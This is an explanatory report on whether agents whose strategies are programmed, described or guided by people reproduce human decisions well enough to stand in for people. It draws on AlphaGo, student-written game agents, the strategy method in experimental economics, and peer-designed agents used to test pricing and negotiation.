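# Human-defined strategies for learning agents, and whether they make agents better stand-ins for people

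## Strategies, learning agents and stand-ins for people

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and changes its choices through experience or data. Researchers and designers often use learning agents in place of people, for example as drivers in a traffic simulation or as the other side in negotiation practice. Such a stand-in, or proxy, is useful only to the extent that it does what people would do, and training an agent to score well does not by itself make it act like a person. One remedy is to have people define the agent's strategy by programming it, describing it or steering the training. This can fail if people don't know how they make decisions, or if the agent departs from the strategy they defined.

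### Strategies and rewards

Chalamish, Sarne and Kraus (2008), in *Programming Agents as a Means of Capturing Self-Strategy*, define "strategy" more strictly than everyday speech does. A strategy is a function S: DP → A, where DP is the set of all decision points in the game and A is the set of actions. A decision point is a stage at which the player has to choose an action. The function picks an action for every decision point, so a plan that covers only the likely situations is not a strategy in this sense.

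Behaviour is the sequence of actions a player takes in a single session, which an observer can see. A strategy also includes what the player would have done at decision points that never came up. Much of the difficulty with stand-ins comes from this unobserved part.

Reinforcement learning is a way for a program to find a strategy, called a "policy", by trial and error. A policy can involve chance. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as π(u | x), which can be read as the probability of taking action u in state x. In each round of training, the agent observes the state, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a reward, a single number that indicates how well it is performing. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the goal as finding the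 policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards.

Somebody has to choose that reward and list the actions, which is one reason Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that people are part of reinforcement learning even when the finished agent runs alone. But the agent earns no reward for resembling people unless the designer includes that in the reward. If an agent can get more reward by doing something no person would do, successful training will teach it to do that.

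### AlphaGo's move 37

The Go program AlphaGo is a good example because DeepMind first trained it to imitate people and then to win. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes both stages. In the first, DeepMind took 30 million positions from games on an online Go server and trained a neural network to give a higher probability to the move the human player made in each. The network correctly predicted the human move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen before.

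The second stage started with a copy of this network, which played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each game, the algorithm made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The reward did not depend on how people play, so any human style that remained came from the first stage. The retrained network beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

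In March 2016 AlphaGo, which combined networks of this kind with a search through possible continuations, played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that its 37th move in the second game was so odd that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in the right place to win the game. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, a figure that AlphaGo itself had calculated from its database of human moves, according to Scharre (2023) in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*. So AlphaGo could estimate what a person would do and then do something else, because it was rewarded for winning.

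Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for a move that Lee himself played two games later, so the figure doesn't show that a move is beyond human players. A low probability under a model of human play means that typical players seldom choose the move, but gifted ones may still find it.

The successor program, AlphaGo Zero, provides firmer evidence because it learned entirely from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on human games. The self-taught network matched professionals' moves less often (in 49.0% of positions, against 54.3%), but the self-taught player was beating the one trained on human games within a day of training. They suggest that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

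That seems right, though the gap is only about five percentage points. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days instead of three, closed part of it by matching professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, so programs do not become steadily less like people as they get stronger. A program can also agree with professionals about half the time and still win because of the moves where it differs, which makes it hard to judge human-likeness from a single percentage.

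Scharre describes similar cases in other games. Libratus, a poker program, sometimes bet twenty times the size of the pot, and a simulated fighter pilot won dogfights with head-on gunshots, a tactic that pilot training bans because of the risk of collision. These behaviors are not defects in an agent meant to win, but they would be serious defects in one meant to show how human gamblers bet or how human pilots fly.

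### What the stand-ins are for

Much of the demand for stand-ins comes from people testing a design. A planner who wants to know whether a new layout of exits will clear a building cannot repeatedly evacuate thousands of volunteers, so they simulate a crowd. Chalamish and colleagues point to traffic and evacuation simulators as cases where the simulated people's behaviour is the weak part. They say that many traffic tools had trouble reproducing real traffic flow, and that behaviour in an evacuation depends on leadership and on psychological and physical factors that the positions of people and walls do not capture. In *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?*, Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014) list parking allocation, security systems and negotiation among the uses for programmed stand-ins.

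The same list includes training, where the agent serves as a partner or opponent for a human learner. An opponent that plays perfectly may teach the learner little about the people she will meet later. An economist can also test market rules by running simulated traders through an auction many times before anyone risks money in it. Some researchers simply want to predict what a population will do (how many will buy, how many will take the left-hand exit) or what one person will decide next.

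The best-playing agent available would be a poor stand-in for these users, because people are often not very good at the task and the simulation has to reproduce that. *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023) reviews research on decisions in changing environments, where people do not always improve with practice and can stay well short of the best result even with full and immediate feedback, unlimited time and large incentives. The paper also cites work on defending computer networks in which algorithms did better when they used a model that predicted human choices accurately than when they assumed that everyone was rational. Reproducing human error accurately is therefore useful in practice, at least where the other party is human.

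### Three kinds of match

Saying that an agent "behaves like people" can mean several things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Two shoppers, Ann and Ben, are each looking for the same lamp. At each shop, they see a price and decide whether to buy or go on to the next shop. Ann buys at any price below 20, and Ben buys at any price below 30. Each rule is a complete strategy because it covers every possible price.

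Now suppose we have only seen Ann and Ben face prices of 15 and 50. Both bought at 15 and walked away from 50. Their records are identical, so an agent built to copy Ben would pass as a perfect copy of Ann. But when a shop then offers the lamp at 25, Ben buys it and Ann moves on.

The first kind of match is between single actions, where the agent and the person choose the same thing in the same situation. The agreement rate is the share of situations in which they do. The copy of Ben agrees with Ann 100% of the time at prices of 15 and 50, and 0% of the time at 25. If prices were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the agreement rate would be 90%. Each rate depends on the mix of situations as well as the agent, so a high rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a high rate in another.

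Matching the average or distribution of people's behaviour is less demanding than matching each person's decisions. Suppose a town has fifty shoppers like Ann and fifty like Ben, and everyone with a limit of 20 gets a stand-in with a limit of 30, and vice versa. At a price of 25, fifty people and fifty stand-ins buy, so the sales figure is exactly right, but no stand-in does what its own person did. This doesn't matter to a shopkeeper deciding how many lamps to order, but one who wants to send personal offers would get every customer wrong. Elmalech and colleagues call comparisons of average behaviour "macro" and comparisons of individual decisions "micro", and they note that earlier work on programmed stand-ins sometimes used one and sometimes the other. They also mention a well-known 1993 result of Gode and Sunder, in which simple simulated traders produced a path of prices resembling that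 of human traders in the same kind of auction. That result is evidence about the market as a whole and doesn't show whether any one simulated trader resembled any one human.

Agreement on every price would still leave the reasoning open. Suppose that prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that each further visit to a shop costs the shopper c in time and fares. A shopper who holds out for a limit of z gains from another visit only if the next price p comes in below z, and then gains z − p. Averaged over all prices, that gain is z²/200. The sensible limit is the one at which the expected gain just equals the cost of the visit:

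z²/200 = c

With a cost of 2 per visit, the limit is 20, the same as Ann's. Chalamish and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this search problem as one of their test games, and its best strategy also uses a fixed threshold.

Suppose Ann has in effect done this sum and refuses to pay 20 or more. Her neighbour Carol also refuses, but only because Carol's sister once paid 20, so the two act the same way at every price. Then bus fares go up and a visit costs 4.50. Ann's limit rises to 30, since 30²/200 is 4.5, while Carol's stays at 20. A stand-in with Ann's reasoning would predict Ann correctly before and after the change, but Carol only before it. Nobody could have worked out from records made before the fare rise, however many there were, whether a person reasoned like Ann or like Carol.

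This is why Gonzalez wants researchers to judge models of human decisions person by person, and by the process as well as the outcome. She writes that researchers usually compare outcomes, and often only averages. That is a problem when a model is applied to a new task, because many models of choice predict behaviour in the task they were built for and fail in closely related ones. A match in reasoning is harder to check than a match in actions, because nobody can observe reasoning directly. But people mostly want stand-ins for situations that have not happened yet, such as a new layout or a new fare, and there two strategies that fit the existing data equally well can lead to different actions.

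### How a person can supply a strategy

The most complete method is to write the rules as a program. The programmer may be an expert, often the simulation's designer, or an ordinary participant, who produces a peer-designed agent. Elmalech and colleagues point out that even people who know the domain well can invent only a limited number of different behaviours, and that each takes time. But a hundred participants who each program their own way of shopping supply a hundred strategies, provided that each can describe what she does.

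A less demanding method is to ask people how much weight they give each goal. In a parking game that Chalamish and colleagues used, each player first stated how much she cared about search time, walking distance to the door and distance to the car exit. An agent can use these weights to decide where to park. But the weights describe what the person wants, not how she would drive, so the agent may pursue her goals in a way she would never have thought of.

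Describing a strategy in plain words takes the least skill from the person, but the most from whoever or whatever has to turn the description into a function. "I buy when it's cheap" is probably true of both Ann and Ben, but it doesn't specify whether either would buy at 25.

People can also guide an agent while it learns. Retzlaff and colleagues list several ways to do this. A person may design the reward, rate what the agent has done, advise an action, say which of two actions she prefers, or demonstrate the task herself. Reward shaping means giving extra reward for behaviour that a person thinks useful. ChatGPT is an example of learning from ratings and preferences. Its developers trained a model to predict human judgements and then trained the chatbot to score well on that model. With all these methods, the person influences the strategy without writing it out, so she may not know what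 the agent will do in a situation that her guidance did not cover.

The alternative to asking people for their strategy is to learn it from records of their behaviour, as in AlphaGo's first stage. Records show what people did, whatever they believe about themselves, but they are a weak guide to situations they barely cover. Ann's two decisions show only that her limit is above 15 and no higher than 50. A program that learned from them might reasonably choose the midpoint, 32.5, and would then buy at 25 on her behalf. Chalamish and colleagues saw the same problem in real simulations, where agents whose strategies came from data gathered in one setting had to act like people in a different one.

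Asking Ann one question would have cleared this up, if she knows the answer. But the same researchers warn that people are often mistaken about how they act. Ann may sincerely report a limit of 20 and still pay 24 at the sixth shop on a wet afternoon.

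## Students who programmed agents to play as they do

Chalamish and colleagues directly tested whether people can write down how they play. In an agent-writing workshop at Bar-Ilan University, 41 computer science students played four simple games and then programmed an agent for each. The researchers told 27 students to make their agents play as they had played, and the other 14 to make agents that scored as well as possible. Each student's grade depended on how well her agents met the assigned goal. The researchers then put each agent in the situations its programmer had faced and counted how often the two chose the same action.

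### The four games

In blackjack, the player tries to get a higher total than the dealer without going over 21, each time choosing to take another card or stop. The dealer must draw until he has at least 17. Cards already dealt stay out of the deck until it runs out, so counting them would help, but most people can't work out the probabilities in their heads.

The price search is a more detailed version of Ann's problem, with a television instead of a lamp. The player knows the average price and how widely prices vary. Each visit takes time, which the game charges as lost wages, and there is a deadline. Unlike Ann, the player can go back to the cheapest shop visited so far.

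The lottery starts with $100 and lasts up to ten rounds. In each round, the player bets any part of her money, with a 60% chance of winning the amount of the bet and a 40% chance of losing it. Every dollar bet returns $1.20 on average, so the strategy with the highest expected total is to bet everything every time:

100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619

But a player who does this ends up with nothing unless she wins all ten rounds, which has a chance of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Even among the students told to score well, few wrote an agent that played this way.

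The parking game has 455 spaces, and the driver sees only the part of the lot near her while other cars come and go. Her score depends on the weights she gave to search time and the two distances, so drivers have different goals. Nobody has worked out the best strategy.

### Replaying the author's decisions

The students first practised until they felt sure of the rules and of their own strategy. They then played at least 20 sessions of each game while the system logged every action. The researchers did not tell them to write agents until after these sessions. The researchers supplied a working program that lacked only the strategy, and the students had to write that part without seeing their logs.

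The students all wrote their strategies as general rules rather than lists of cases, but the rules differed a good deal. Some shoppers stopped at a certain price, others after a certain time or number of shops. Some drivers took the first free space, while others held out for one near the door.

To compare an agent with its author, the researchers dealt it the same cards or showed it the same prices. The lottery and the parking game needed an extra step, because each choice affects the decisions that follow. An agent that bets $75 where its author bet $5 will have a different sum of money in the next round. The researchers therefore recorded the agent's choice but carried out the author's, so that both faced the next decision from the same position.

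The researchers calculated an agreement rate for each session and averaged it over the author's first 20 sessions. Suppose a student takes two cards and then stops, while her agent takes one card and stops. The first card matches and the second doesn't. The researchers counted the final stop as a match, because an agent that stops after one card would presumably have stopped after two. The rate for that hand is therefore 2/3.

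Because bets can take any value, the researchers counted an agent's bet as a match if it was within 20% of the student's. If the student bet $50, for example, any bet from $40 to $60 matched. They say they chose the 20% margin arbitrarily and that a wider one would have produced higher match rates.

### How close the agents came

| | Blackjack | Price search | Lottery | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
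| Average agreement, agents written to copy | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Average agreement, agents written to score well | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Share of copying agents at 0.8 or above | 62% | 30% | 22% | 70% |

Chalamish and colleagues conclude that a large portion of people can capture their own strategy in games like these with reasonable precision, but the figures seem to support a weaker claim. Every decision in blackjack and the price search has two options, so an agent choosing at random would match its author about half the time. The copying agents closed 56% of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement in blackjack, and 40% in the price search.

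A coin toss isn't even a demanding comparison. A student who visits five shops decides four times to go on and once to stop, so an agent that never stopped would match four of her five decisions. Likewise, nearly everyone stops at 20 in blackjack and takes a card at 6, and an agent gets credit for those decisions whoever wrote it. The lottery and the parking game offer more than two options, so chance agreement is lower there, and 0.77 in parking is probably a better result than 0.78 in blackjack. (Even in parking, though, a driver in a one-way lane often has little choice.)

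On the other hand, a perfect copy can score well below 1. People forget which shop was cheapest or miscalculate a percentage, and some deliberately choose at random. If a student makes one of two choices with probability p, and her agent independently does the same, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. About 28% of the students used chance in their strategies. The researchers ran these agents 100 times and averaged the results, but averaging doesn't remove this limit on the score.

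In blackjack and in the search, agents written to score well matched the students who wrote them almost as closely as agents written to copy those students did, and the differences were not statistically significant. The students may have been playing to win themselves, so that an agent written to win would also play as they did. Or most of the agreement may come from the game, in which case any competent agent might match any competent student about as well. Running each agent on another student's sessions would help to separate these explanations, but Chalamish and colleagues report no such comparison. The instruction to copy clearly helped only in the lottery, and fewer than half of the copying agents there (44%) agreed with their students at least half the time.

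The parking result is odder still, because the agents written to score well matched their authors significantly better than the copies did. The researchers trace this to a few very poor copies. About 15% of the copies, written by four students, scored below 0.5, while the rest averaged 0.85. When agents below 0.5 were left out of both groups, the two averages were similar. This accounts for the difference in averages but not for why those four students' copies failed. Anyone who used the students' agents in a simulated car park would include the bad copies too, unless they could identify them.

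### What the authors knew about their agents

The students were poor at predicting how closely their agents would match them. The correlation between their predictions and the results was 0.27 in blackjack and between −0.10 and 0.06 in the other games. With 27 people, even 0.27 could easily be chance. Students who said their strategy was complete when they started the recorded games did no better than those who said it wasn't.

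The five students who described themselves best in each game ranked near the middle in the other three, with an average rank between 12 and 16 out of 27. So a designer can't identify reliable authors by asking them how they did or by testing them on a different task. Most of the students were still confident about the exercise, and only 11% doubted that people could write agents that copied them.

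In the last phase, the researchers offered students in the copying group the logs of their own games and a chance to revise their agents. Seven students revised their agents in blackjack, 13 in the search, 16 in the lottery and seven in parking. Their average agreement rose significantly in the lottery, from 0.50 to 0.58, and in parking, from 0.76 to 0.83. It rose from 0.74 to 0.76 in blackjack and from 0.658 to 0.659 in the search.

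These gains are encouraging, but the students chose whether to revise their agents, and the researchers scored the revised agents on the same games the students had just studied. The researchers read the code to make sure nobody had written in particular situations from the logs, but a student could still have adjusted a general rule, such as a typical bet, to fit those 20 sessions. Only new sessions would show whether the revised agent plays more like her in general or just fits her logs better.

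### Stating choices in advance

Experimental economists had been asking people for complete strategies long before this. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the practice to Reinhard Selten. Earlier experimenters had asked participants to write down a reason for every choice as they played, and then sorted the reasons into types. In 1967, Selten proposed that participants first play the game until they understood it and then write out a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Chalamish and colleagues followed much the same order, but had students write a program instead of a plan.

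Most economists now use a simpler version, known as the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. The experimenter then applies the answer for the situation that comes up. This method collects more decisions, as Brandts and Charness show with a game that Charness had run with Matthew Rabin. One player could either end the game or pass the decision to a partner, and only five of 66 first players passed it on. The experiment would have recorded only five partners' decisions if partners had chosen when their turn came, but it recorded 66 because they answered in advance.

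In *Evaluating the Applicability of Peer-Designed Agents for Mechanism Evaluation*, Elmalech and Sarne (2013) point out that a participant in the strategy method lists a choice for each situation, while a programmer has to come up with a coherent rule. Listing is quicker when the only decision is whether to accept an offer. But a list becomes impractical when there are thousands of possible situations, and it is no use if the setting changes slightly, whereas a rule may still apply.

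Both methods have the weakness that a person may not do what she said she would. One common explanation is that she is in a "cold" emotional state when she answers a questionnaire about what she would do if a partner cheated her, and in a "hot" one when a partner has just cheated her. The economist Alvin Roth offered another explanation, arguing that people who must submit a whole strategy think about each situation differently from people who can concentrate on the situations that arise.

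Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of stated and live choices. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. If emotion were the main cause, the differences should appear mostly in games that provoke it, but the pattern is weak. Of the 22 comparisons they judged to involve emotion, four found a difference, 12 found none, and six were mixed. Of the other seven, four found no difference and three were mixed. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

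Punishment looks like an exception. All five studies with evidence on it found that people punished others, or rejected unfair offers, more often in live play than when they chose in advance. The most extreme case is an experiment by Brosig and colleagues in which punishing a selfish partner cost little, where 42% of people did it live and nobody did when choosing in advance. In an earlier experiment by Brandts and Charness, people punished a partner who had lied and then acted against them 56% of the time live and 28% of the time in advance. For a partner who had acted against them without lying, the rates were 27% and 12%. Lying roughly doubled punishment under both methods, but a stand-in built from the stated choices would punish about half as often as the people it replaced.

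The 16 findings of no difference are limited evidence that the method doesn't affect behaviour. Some of the studies were small (one compared 19 people with 19 others), and a small study can easily miss a real difference. Brandts and Charness caution that publication bias may have affected which results were available to them. Many of the studies also compared group averages, which is a less demanding test than comparing individuals. In a market-entry game studied by Seale and Rapoport, the average number of players entering hardly depended on the method, but individual behaviour did.

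Sonnemans (2000) did compare individuals, in a task much like the price search. Participants asked a computer for bids on an article, paid for each new bid, and decided when to sell. Each also submitted a strategy, which the experimenter ran on the same bids. Participants' decisions matched those of their strategies in 91.8% of cases, far above the 0.70 that Chalamish and colleagues found. But Sonnemans's participants alternated between playing and stating a strategy for 20 periods, and could change the strategy after each one. They may have described themselves more accurately with practice, or started to follow the rules they had written down.

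### Strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma shows why economists ask people for their strategies. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base her choice on what the other did before, so the number of possible strategies becomes enormous. Romero and Rosokha (2023) describe two general ways to find out which strategies people use: asking for them, as Selten did, or inferring them from people's actions.

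Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used both. They had participants specify strategies for a version of the game with no fixed last round, in which each player sees what the other has done. Three simple strategies made up most of those chosen. Always Defect defects in every round. Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. Grim cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round.

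They also tried to infer the strategies statistically from round-by-round choices, which worked fairly well. As with Ann and Ben, this method can only work when play reaches situations where the strategies differ. Against a partner who always cooperates, Tit-for-Tat and Grim both cooperate in every round, so no statistical method could tell them apart. If the partner defects in the third round and then cooperates again, both players defect in the fourth, but in the fifth Tit-for-Tat cooperates while Grim keeps defecting. If players state their strategies, the two can be told apart even when the partner never defects.

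People may not be so grim in live play. Offerman and colleagues, in an experiment that Brandts and Charness also include, had people make a choice and submit a strategy for a game of cooperation between successive players. When the experimenters recommended a strategy of the Grim type, eight of 30 choices contradicted that person's submitted strategy, compared with three of 31 without a recommendation. Most of the eight came from people who had adopted the recommended strategy and then cooperated when it required defection. Live play was gentler than the stated plan in this case, so making every stand-in more vindictive would be the wrong way to correct for the cold state.

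### What programming does to the programmer

So far this report has considered only whether a person's description of her strategy is accurate, assuming that writing it doesn't change her. Elmalech and colleagues tested whether writing an agent changes the person who writes it, using a game that people tend to play badly for a psychological reason.

The player sees three doors and earns points by clicking on her chosen door. Switching to another door uses a click. An unused door shrinks a little each turn and eventually vanishes unless she clicks on it in time. She has 50 clicks to explore, which don't count toward her score, and then 50 that do. All three doors give an average of 6 points a click, so in the second half she should pick one and stay with it. A player who switches ten times in that half loses ten scoring clicks and earns about 240 points instead of 300. People switch anyway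 because they don't like to lose an option.

Elmalech and colleagues let all their students practise and then split them at random. Of the 31 who only played the game, 32% never switched in the paid half, compared with 65% of the 48 who wrote an agent before playing the game themselves. Writing the agent also closed 64% of the gap between the average score and the best possible one. The students couldn't run their agents while writing them, so they had not learned by trial and error.

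The agents performed like the students who had written agents, and significantly differently from the students who had not. This suggests that students changed their strategies while writing their agents, and that each finished agent already played its student's new strategy. The agents may well have been faithful copies of the students who wrote them, at least on average, but they were poor copies of people who had never written one.

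A second experiment in *Peer Designed Agents* (Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, 2014) compared how 36 students played a game before and after writing an agent. The students tried to break through a perimeter patrolled by robots, choosing the segment where the robots were least likely to catch them. Their performance changed significantly in ten of the 12 versions of the game, mostly for the better. This evidence is weaker than that from the doors experiment, which compared separate groups. Here every student wrote an agent between the two rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from playing a second time.

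This complicates the results of Chalamish and colleagues, who compared each agent with games its student had played before writing it. Suppose a student bets cautiously for 20 sessions and then realises, while programming, that the odds favour larger bets. Her agent bets more, so the agreement rate is low, but the rate can't show whether she misremembered her old play or accurately described how she would play now. The copying agents did not score significantly better than their students had, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. But the students never played again after writing their agents, so nobody knows whether the agents were closer to how they played before programming or how they would have played afterwards.

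How much the change matters to a designer depends on whom the agents are supposed to represent. It may not matter, and could even help, if she wants to know how people will behave after thinking a problem through. But if her simulation needs to include people who try to keep every door open, agents like these would give her too few of them. Elmalech and colleagues advise designers to measure the change in their own setting, which means recruiting some people who play without programming anything.

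Elmalech and colleagues recruited 100 people online and had half of them describe their strategy in words before playing the doors game. Writing the description had no significant effect on how they played, so asking people for a description might be safer than asking them to program an agent. But most of these people were not programmers, so they aren't directly comparable with the students.

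## Programmed agents in place of shoppers and negotiators

An agent can be a poor copy of its author and still be useful in a simulation, as long as a group of such agents leads the designer to the same decision as a group of people would. Elmalech and Sarne tested this for a shopkeeper choosing between three methods of setting her price. Trying the methods on real customers could cost her a lot of money, so she might prefer to try them on agents programmed by students.

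### Where to shop next

The customers face a harder version of Ann's problem. Ann's shops were all alike, so she only had to decide when to stop looking. In this game each shop has its own likely prices and cost of visiting, so customers also have to decide where to go next.

The economist Martin Weitzman published the best strategy for problems of this kind in 1979. It gives each shop a threshold, r, which works like Ann's limit: the average saving from a visit just equals its cost. If a visit costs c and f(x) is the probability density of the shop's price x, the threshold solves this equation:

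c = ∫ (r − x) f(x) dx, over all prices x up to r

If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100, f(x) is 1/100 and the integral comes to r²/200, so the thresholds match Ann's limits, 20 for a visit that costs 2 and 30 for one that costs 4.50. The shopper starts with the shop that has the lowest threshold and works upwards, stopping when she has found a price below the thresholds of all the shops she hasn't visited.

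Elmalech and Sarne point out that this strategy is far from intuitive. Only prices below r enter the calculation, so how far a shop's prices might exceed r makes no difference. Suppose one shop's prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and another's between 40 and 60, and each costs 2 to visit. The threshold is 20 for the first shop and about 49 for the second, so the shopper should try the first one first. Someone who compared average prices would see no reason to prefer either, because both shops charge 50 on average.

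### Agents and people in the same shops

Each game had eight shops. Seven had randomly generated price distributions between 0 and 100, and a visit to any shop cost between 1 and 10. The eighth shop belonged to the shopkeeper, who charged a fixed price. A higher price earns her more per sale but makes the buyer more likely to find a better offer first, so the best price depends on how buyers search.

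Her three pricing methods make different assumptions about how buyers search. One assumes that buyers follow Weitzman's strategy. Another assumes that they always visit the shop where the average price plus the cost of the visit is lowest. The third assumes that they weigh the chance of finding a price lower than their best so far against the cost of the visit.

Computer science students wrote 31 agents for an operating systems course. Their grades depended partly on how little the agents spent, so they were rewarded for writing agents that shopped well rather than agents that shopped as they would themselves. The 150 human shoppers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Fifty played under each pricing method, and the 40% who spent least earned double pay.

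Elmalech and Sarne compared the agents' averages with the people's on three measures:

| | Price set for optimal buyers | Price set for buyers who go by averages | Price set for buyers who weigh chance against cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's total expense | Similar (p = 0.34) | Different (p < 0.001) | Similar (p = 0.065) |
| Number of shops visited | Different (p < 0.001) | Different (p < 0.001) | Different (p < 0.001) |
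| Shopkeeper's revenue | Different (p < 0.001) | Different (p < 0.001) | Similar (p = 0.019) |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if agents and people really had the same average. Elmalech and Sarne called two averages different only if p was below 0.001, which makes it easier for agents to count as similar to people. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, the revenue in the last column would also count as different, and only two of the nine combinations would count as similar. Even in those two, there might be a difference too small for the experiment to detect.

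Relying on the agents would have led the shopkeeper to the wrong decision. She earned most from the agents with the method that assumes buyers go by averages, but most from people with the method that assumes they weigh chance against cost. A pilot study might not have revealed the problem. If she had compared agents and people only under the method that worked best with people, she would have seen similar revenue from both, and might then have trusted the agents to evaluate the other two methods.

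The students' code may explain why the agents favoured the method based on averages. About two thirds of the agents used a shop's average price directly in their search, which Weitzman's strategy does not do. Elmalech and Sarne had thought this likely, because a program can calculate an average more easily than a person can.

The students might have shopped differently from the people online even without programming agents. To check this, Elmalech and Sarne had 50 computer science students who had not written agents play the game themselves, with the price set for optimal buyers. They spent 23.8 on average, against 24.6 for the people online, and visited 1.62 shops against 1.69. Neither difference was significant, and the shopkeeper's revenue was almost the same. So the gap seems to come from the difference between playing the game and programming an agent for it. The experiment with the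 vanishing doors found something similar, but grading could also explain the result there. A student who plays casually may work much harder on an agent that counts towards her degree.

### Different mistakes

When the shopkeeper set her price for optimal buyers, agents and people spent about the same in total but visited different numbers of shops. Elmalech and Sarne also compared spending on each of the 100 search problems and found that agents and people differed on most of them, even under methods where their overall averages were close.

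In a further experiment, Elmalech and Sarne compared individual decisions with those that Weitzman's optimal strategy prescribes in the same situation. The agents made the optimal decision 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.3% for 22 newly recruited people. They describe the agents' strategies as more than twice as close to optimal, though the ratio of these figures is slightly less than two. The best of the 22 people made the optimal decision 34.5% of the time, less often than the average agent.

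People had most trouble choosing which shop to visit. On the first move, they picked the best of eight shops about 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the agents and 12.5% for a random choice. People and agents differed much less when deciding whether to keep looking. A simulation that used these agents would understate how often customers visit the wrong shop first, and a shopkeeper may get much of her trade from those customers.

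### Predicting a whole population

Some users need to know how behaviour varies across a population, because an average can mislead them. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. If the sum is $100, and half of all players accept anything from $10 upwards while the other half insist on at least $50, the average minimum acceptable offer is $30. But a proposer who offers $30 is refused half the time and keeps $35 on average, which is less than the $50 she would keep by offering $50, which every player accepts.

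*Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People* (Mash, Lin and Sarne, 2014) tested whether programmed agents could reproduce a distribution of this kind. It used three games, with eight settings in total. In one game, two shoppers search separately and then both get the lower of the prices they found. Another was a simplified blackjack. The last was the centipede game, in which two players alternate, and each can either take three quarters of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot.

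Students played each game and then programmed the strategy they had used, which produced 132 working agents. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of 573 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions.

The test showed no significant difference in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blackjack and one version of the shopping game, where the students' own play had also differed significantly from that of the people online. Mash and colleagues conclude that programmed agents work well if the people who write them play like the population of interest. They advise designers to check this first, and found that fairly small samples from the two groups were enough for the check.

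This is the most encouraging result so far, but the six successes come from only two games and 92 agents, since each agent played every version of its game. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Elmalech and Sarne. Their students played much like the people online, but the students' agents behaved differently from both groups. Similarity between programmers and the population may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

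The studies probably disagree for two reasons. Mash and colleagues asked students to program the strategy they used, whereas Elmalech and Sarne's students' grades depended on spending little. The shopping games also differed. In Mash and colleagues' version, every shop had the same range of prices and the same cost, so players only had to decide when to stop and never had to choose between different shops, which is where Elmalech and Sarne found the widest gap between agents and people.

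Mash and colleagues also tried to build agents without student programmers, by asking the people online to describe their strategies in words and then writing the agents themselves. Most descriptions were too vague to program. Only 38% were usable in the shopping game, 46% in blackjack and 19% in the centipede game. One blackjack player, for example, said they would stop when the total was "close" to 21, without saying how close.

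The agents built from usable descriptions did worse than the students' agents. Their results differed significantly from the population's in five of the eight settings, even though the people who wrote the descriptions came from that population. Mash and colleagues suggest that programmers may be better at generalising and expressing their strategies. Another possibility is that people who can state an exact rule play differently from people who can't, in which case discarding the vague descriptions left an unrepresentative group. Describing a strategy may change a person less than programming it does, as the doors experiment suggested, but this advantage is of little use if most descriptions can't be turned into agents.

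### Testing a negotiator

A developer whose program negotiates with people has to recruit new volunteers to test each new version. Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, asked whether agents written by students could take the volunteers' place. Their experiments involved more than 300 people and about 50 agents. As in Elmalech and Sarne's study, the goal was to do well, and the researchers told the human negotiators to get the best agreement they could. The people who negotiated were not the ones who wrote the agents.

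They tested two negotiation programs by researchers, KBAgent and QOAgent, in two scenarios. An employer and a job candidate bargained over the terms of a contract, with 1,296 possible agreements, and England and Zimbabwe bargained over a tobacco treaty, with 576. For each role, Lin and colleagues compared the program's score with what an ordinary negotiator got in the same role. Subtracting one from the other gives the program's advantage:

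| Role | KBAgent, facing students' agents | KBAgent, facing people | QOAgent, facing students' agents | QOAgent, facing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | +69.5 | +49.0 | +97.9 | −6.4 |
| Job candidate | +60.7 | +153.8 | +41.7 | +68.9 |
| England | +468.2 | +306.1 | +411.6 | +70.5 |
| Zimbabwe | +69.2 | +341.8 | +47.2 | +195.3 |

(In the columns for students' agents, the ordinary negotiator is a student's agent facing another student's agent. In the columns for people, it is a person facing another person.)

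The results with the students' agents and with people have the same sign in seven of the eight comparisons, but they differ in size. Judging by the students' agents, QOAgent's advantage as England was nearly six times what it turned out to be against people. Lin and colleagues claim only that the agents predict whether a program will outscore people, not by how much.

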